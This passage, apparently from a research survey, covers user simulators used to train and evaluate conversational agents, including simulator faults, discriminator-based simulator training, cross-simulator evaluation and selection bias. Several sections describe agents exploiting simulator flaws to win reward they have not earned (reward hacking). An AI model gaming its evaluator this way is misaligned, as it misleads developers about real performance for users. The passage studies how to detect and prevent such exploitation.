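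Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found violations in 24.4% of successful conversations. They used GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 tasks, with seven models as the customer. Their figure is not directly comparable with the one from ARGUS, because the rules, tasks and judges differed. It may also be too low, because the language-model judge found no violations in 23 of the 54 telecom conversations where the simulated customer failed to take a required action, such as changing a phone setting.

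The most common violation was giving out information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, and the rate rose slightly in most comparisons. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer but lowered success by 51.5 points. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor way to detect the mistake that simulators make most often.

Early disclosure matters more in training than these small changes suggest. In successful conversations with customers who gave out too much information, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked fewer questions. Reinforcement learning would give the agent the same reward for doing less of the work. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that agents rewarded only for success could learn to exploit such shortcuts, though neither project tested this by training agents.

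Both projects measure how well simulators follow written instructions, and a simulator that followed them perfectly would still differ from real users. A real customer may well open with a name and phone number, for example, even if the benchmark's instructions forbid it. However, simulators that disclose details early probably do depart from human behaviour, because the people in the τ-bench study gave less specific information per message than many simulators did.

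### Tests that miss bad simulators

Developers need a way to check a simulator before trusting its forecasts. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the available checks by planting ten faults in a simulator. For example, they told it to pursue a different goal, approve broken work or favour one agent.

Three earlier sets of tests each detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, and simulators that approved broken work got higher combined scores on them than sound simulators did. A new set of tests detected all ten faults, although the same researchers designed both the faults and the tests.

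Faults were much harder to detect when only some conversations had them. The new ranking test scored a sound set of conversations above a faulty one 99% of the time when every sampled conversation involving the favoured agent had the fault, but 55% of the time, little better than chance, when 10% of them did.

Comparing whole populations of simulated and real users can also be misleading. The normal simulator in this study talked for longer than real users. Cutting its conversations short made its average behaviour look more realistic, even though the simulated users then left before checking the agent's work. Population averages can also miss individual errors. If a simulator swapped two customers' goals, the totals would stay the same.

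The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as apps and designs. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that most closely matched real users, either as a group or individually. This agrees with what Bernard and Balog found two years earlier in a different kind of task.

### An updated simulator as a forecaster

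Updating a simulator can make it better at predicting results with real users if the updates make it behave more like those users. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, updated a simulator this way for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They wanted the simulated users to expose the chatbot's failures, which requires simulated users to resist advice or express distress as real users do.

The method starts with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on as many as 160,000 real sessions, and then repeats four steps:

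1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots.
2. A discriminator learns to distinguish these conversations from real ones, giving a probability $p_t$ that the session is real after each user message.
3. The program finds the least convincing messages and samples eight alternatives for each.
4. The simulator learns to prefer the most convincing alternative over an unconvincing one.

Each message's score is the change it makes to the discriminator's log-odds:

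$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% scores −1.39. The program keeps a pair of messages only if the better one has a positive score and the worse one a negative score.

After three rounds, the discriminator was much worse at telling the simulator from real users. Failure rates in the simulator's conversations also correlated strongly with those in real ones, and the mix of failures was similar. This is good evidence that the simulator can be used to compare chatbots or types of failure, but it does not establish that the rates themselves match, because the correlation would be perfect even if every simulated rate were exactly half the real one.

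Each round uses a new discriminator and a fixed set of message pairs. Zhu and colleagues argue that this setup prevents the simulator from exploiting the discriminator. It at least limits this problem, which arose when UserLM-2.0 trained against a frozen discriminator.

The simulator in *DIAL* adapts to the discriminator, and the chatbots in the experiment were a fixed set of 14. *DIAL* therefore supports updating a simulator with human data, but it doesn't test one that changes in response to an agent. After training, its simulator is frozen and human-trained like the one in *MIMESIS*, which also forecast success more accurately than leading general models.

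### Several simulators as forecasters

Researchers who build teaching software faced the same problem before language models. They used a model of student learning to design a teaching policy, which decides what a student should practise next, and often used the same model to predict how well the policy would work. In one case, a single model predicted that an adaptive policy would beat the baseline, but the policy did no better with real students.

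Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed testing each policy with several student models, including ones that had no part in designing it. Cross-simulator evaluation applies the same idea to conversational agents. The results form a matrix, as in this invented example:

| Agent | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agent | 65% | 63% | 64% |
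| New agent trained with A | 85% | 60% | 58% |
| New agent trained with B | 70% | 84% | 69% |

Each new agent beats the existing one by about 20 points with the simulator it trained with. The first does worse than the existing agent with the other two simulators, so its advantage probably comes from exploiting simulator A. The second beats the existing agent with all three and would be the better choice for a trial with people. Averaging each agent's scores would hide the first agent's weakness, because its average of 67.7% is still higher than the existing agent's 64%.

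Even when several simulators agree, their prediction can be wrong for real users. In a later teaching experiment, several student models predicted that a simple adaptive policy would beat the baseline, but the two did not differ significantly with real students. These students differed from the ones whose data was used to build the models, and they saw the problems in a different order. All the models shared these two weaknesses, so comparing their predictions could not reveal either one.

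The same applies when all the language models playing customers are too lenient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

### Why the training simulator should not grade the agent

Training selects whatever scores well with the simulator, including behaviour that the simulator overrates. Write the simulated score as the real score plus an error:

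$$J(\pi,\sigma) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the highest simulated score, and $\pi^*$ the policy that would do best with people. Since $\hat{\pi}$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ in simulation,

$$e(\hat{\pi}) - e(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; 0$$

Suppose the policy with the highest simulator score is selected. If it succeeds with 60% of real people and the best policy would succeed with 70%, the simulator must overrate the selected policy by at least 10 points more than it overrates the best one. This minimum grows with the gap between the two policies' real success rates. Real training only approximates the highest-scoring policy, but it also favors policies that the simulator overrates.

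According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), many recent studies of AI tutors use simulated students for both training and evaluation, but little work has measured how good the simulations are.

A held-out simulator avoids this bias only as long as it isn't used to select the agent. If a developer tests 50 saved versions of an agent with it and keeps the one that scores highest, that score will tend to overstate how good the version is. The final test then needs real users or a simulator that wasn't used in the selection.

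A co-evolving simulator adds another problem, because its score can change even when the agent does not. Jain and Sandhu kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, and the average reward ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Updating a simulator during training can change it just as substantially. If agent $\pi_1$ and simulator $\sigma_1$ become $\pi_2$ and $\sigma_2$, the change in score has two parts:

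$$J(\pi_2,\sigma_2)-J(\pi_1,\sigma_1) = \underbrace{J(\pi_2,\sigma_1)-J(\pi_1,\sigma_1)}_{\text{change in the agent}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_2,\sigma_2)-J(\pi_2,\sigma_1)}_{\text{change in the simulator}}$$

An agent's score can stay at 70% because nothing improved, or because the agent gained 15 points while an adversarial simulator became 15 points harder. If the agent and simulator share a reward, the score can rise because the simulated user has become more helpful, as happened in Takanobu and colleagues' experiment.

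A developer who trains with a co-evolving simulator can still measure progress by testing every version of the agent with the same frozen panel of held-out simulators. The panel will go out of date. When the developer replaces it, they can test the same few agents with the old panel, the new panel and a small group of people to see how much of any change in the scores comes from the new panel.
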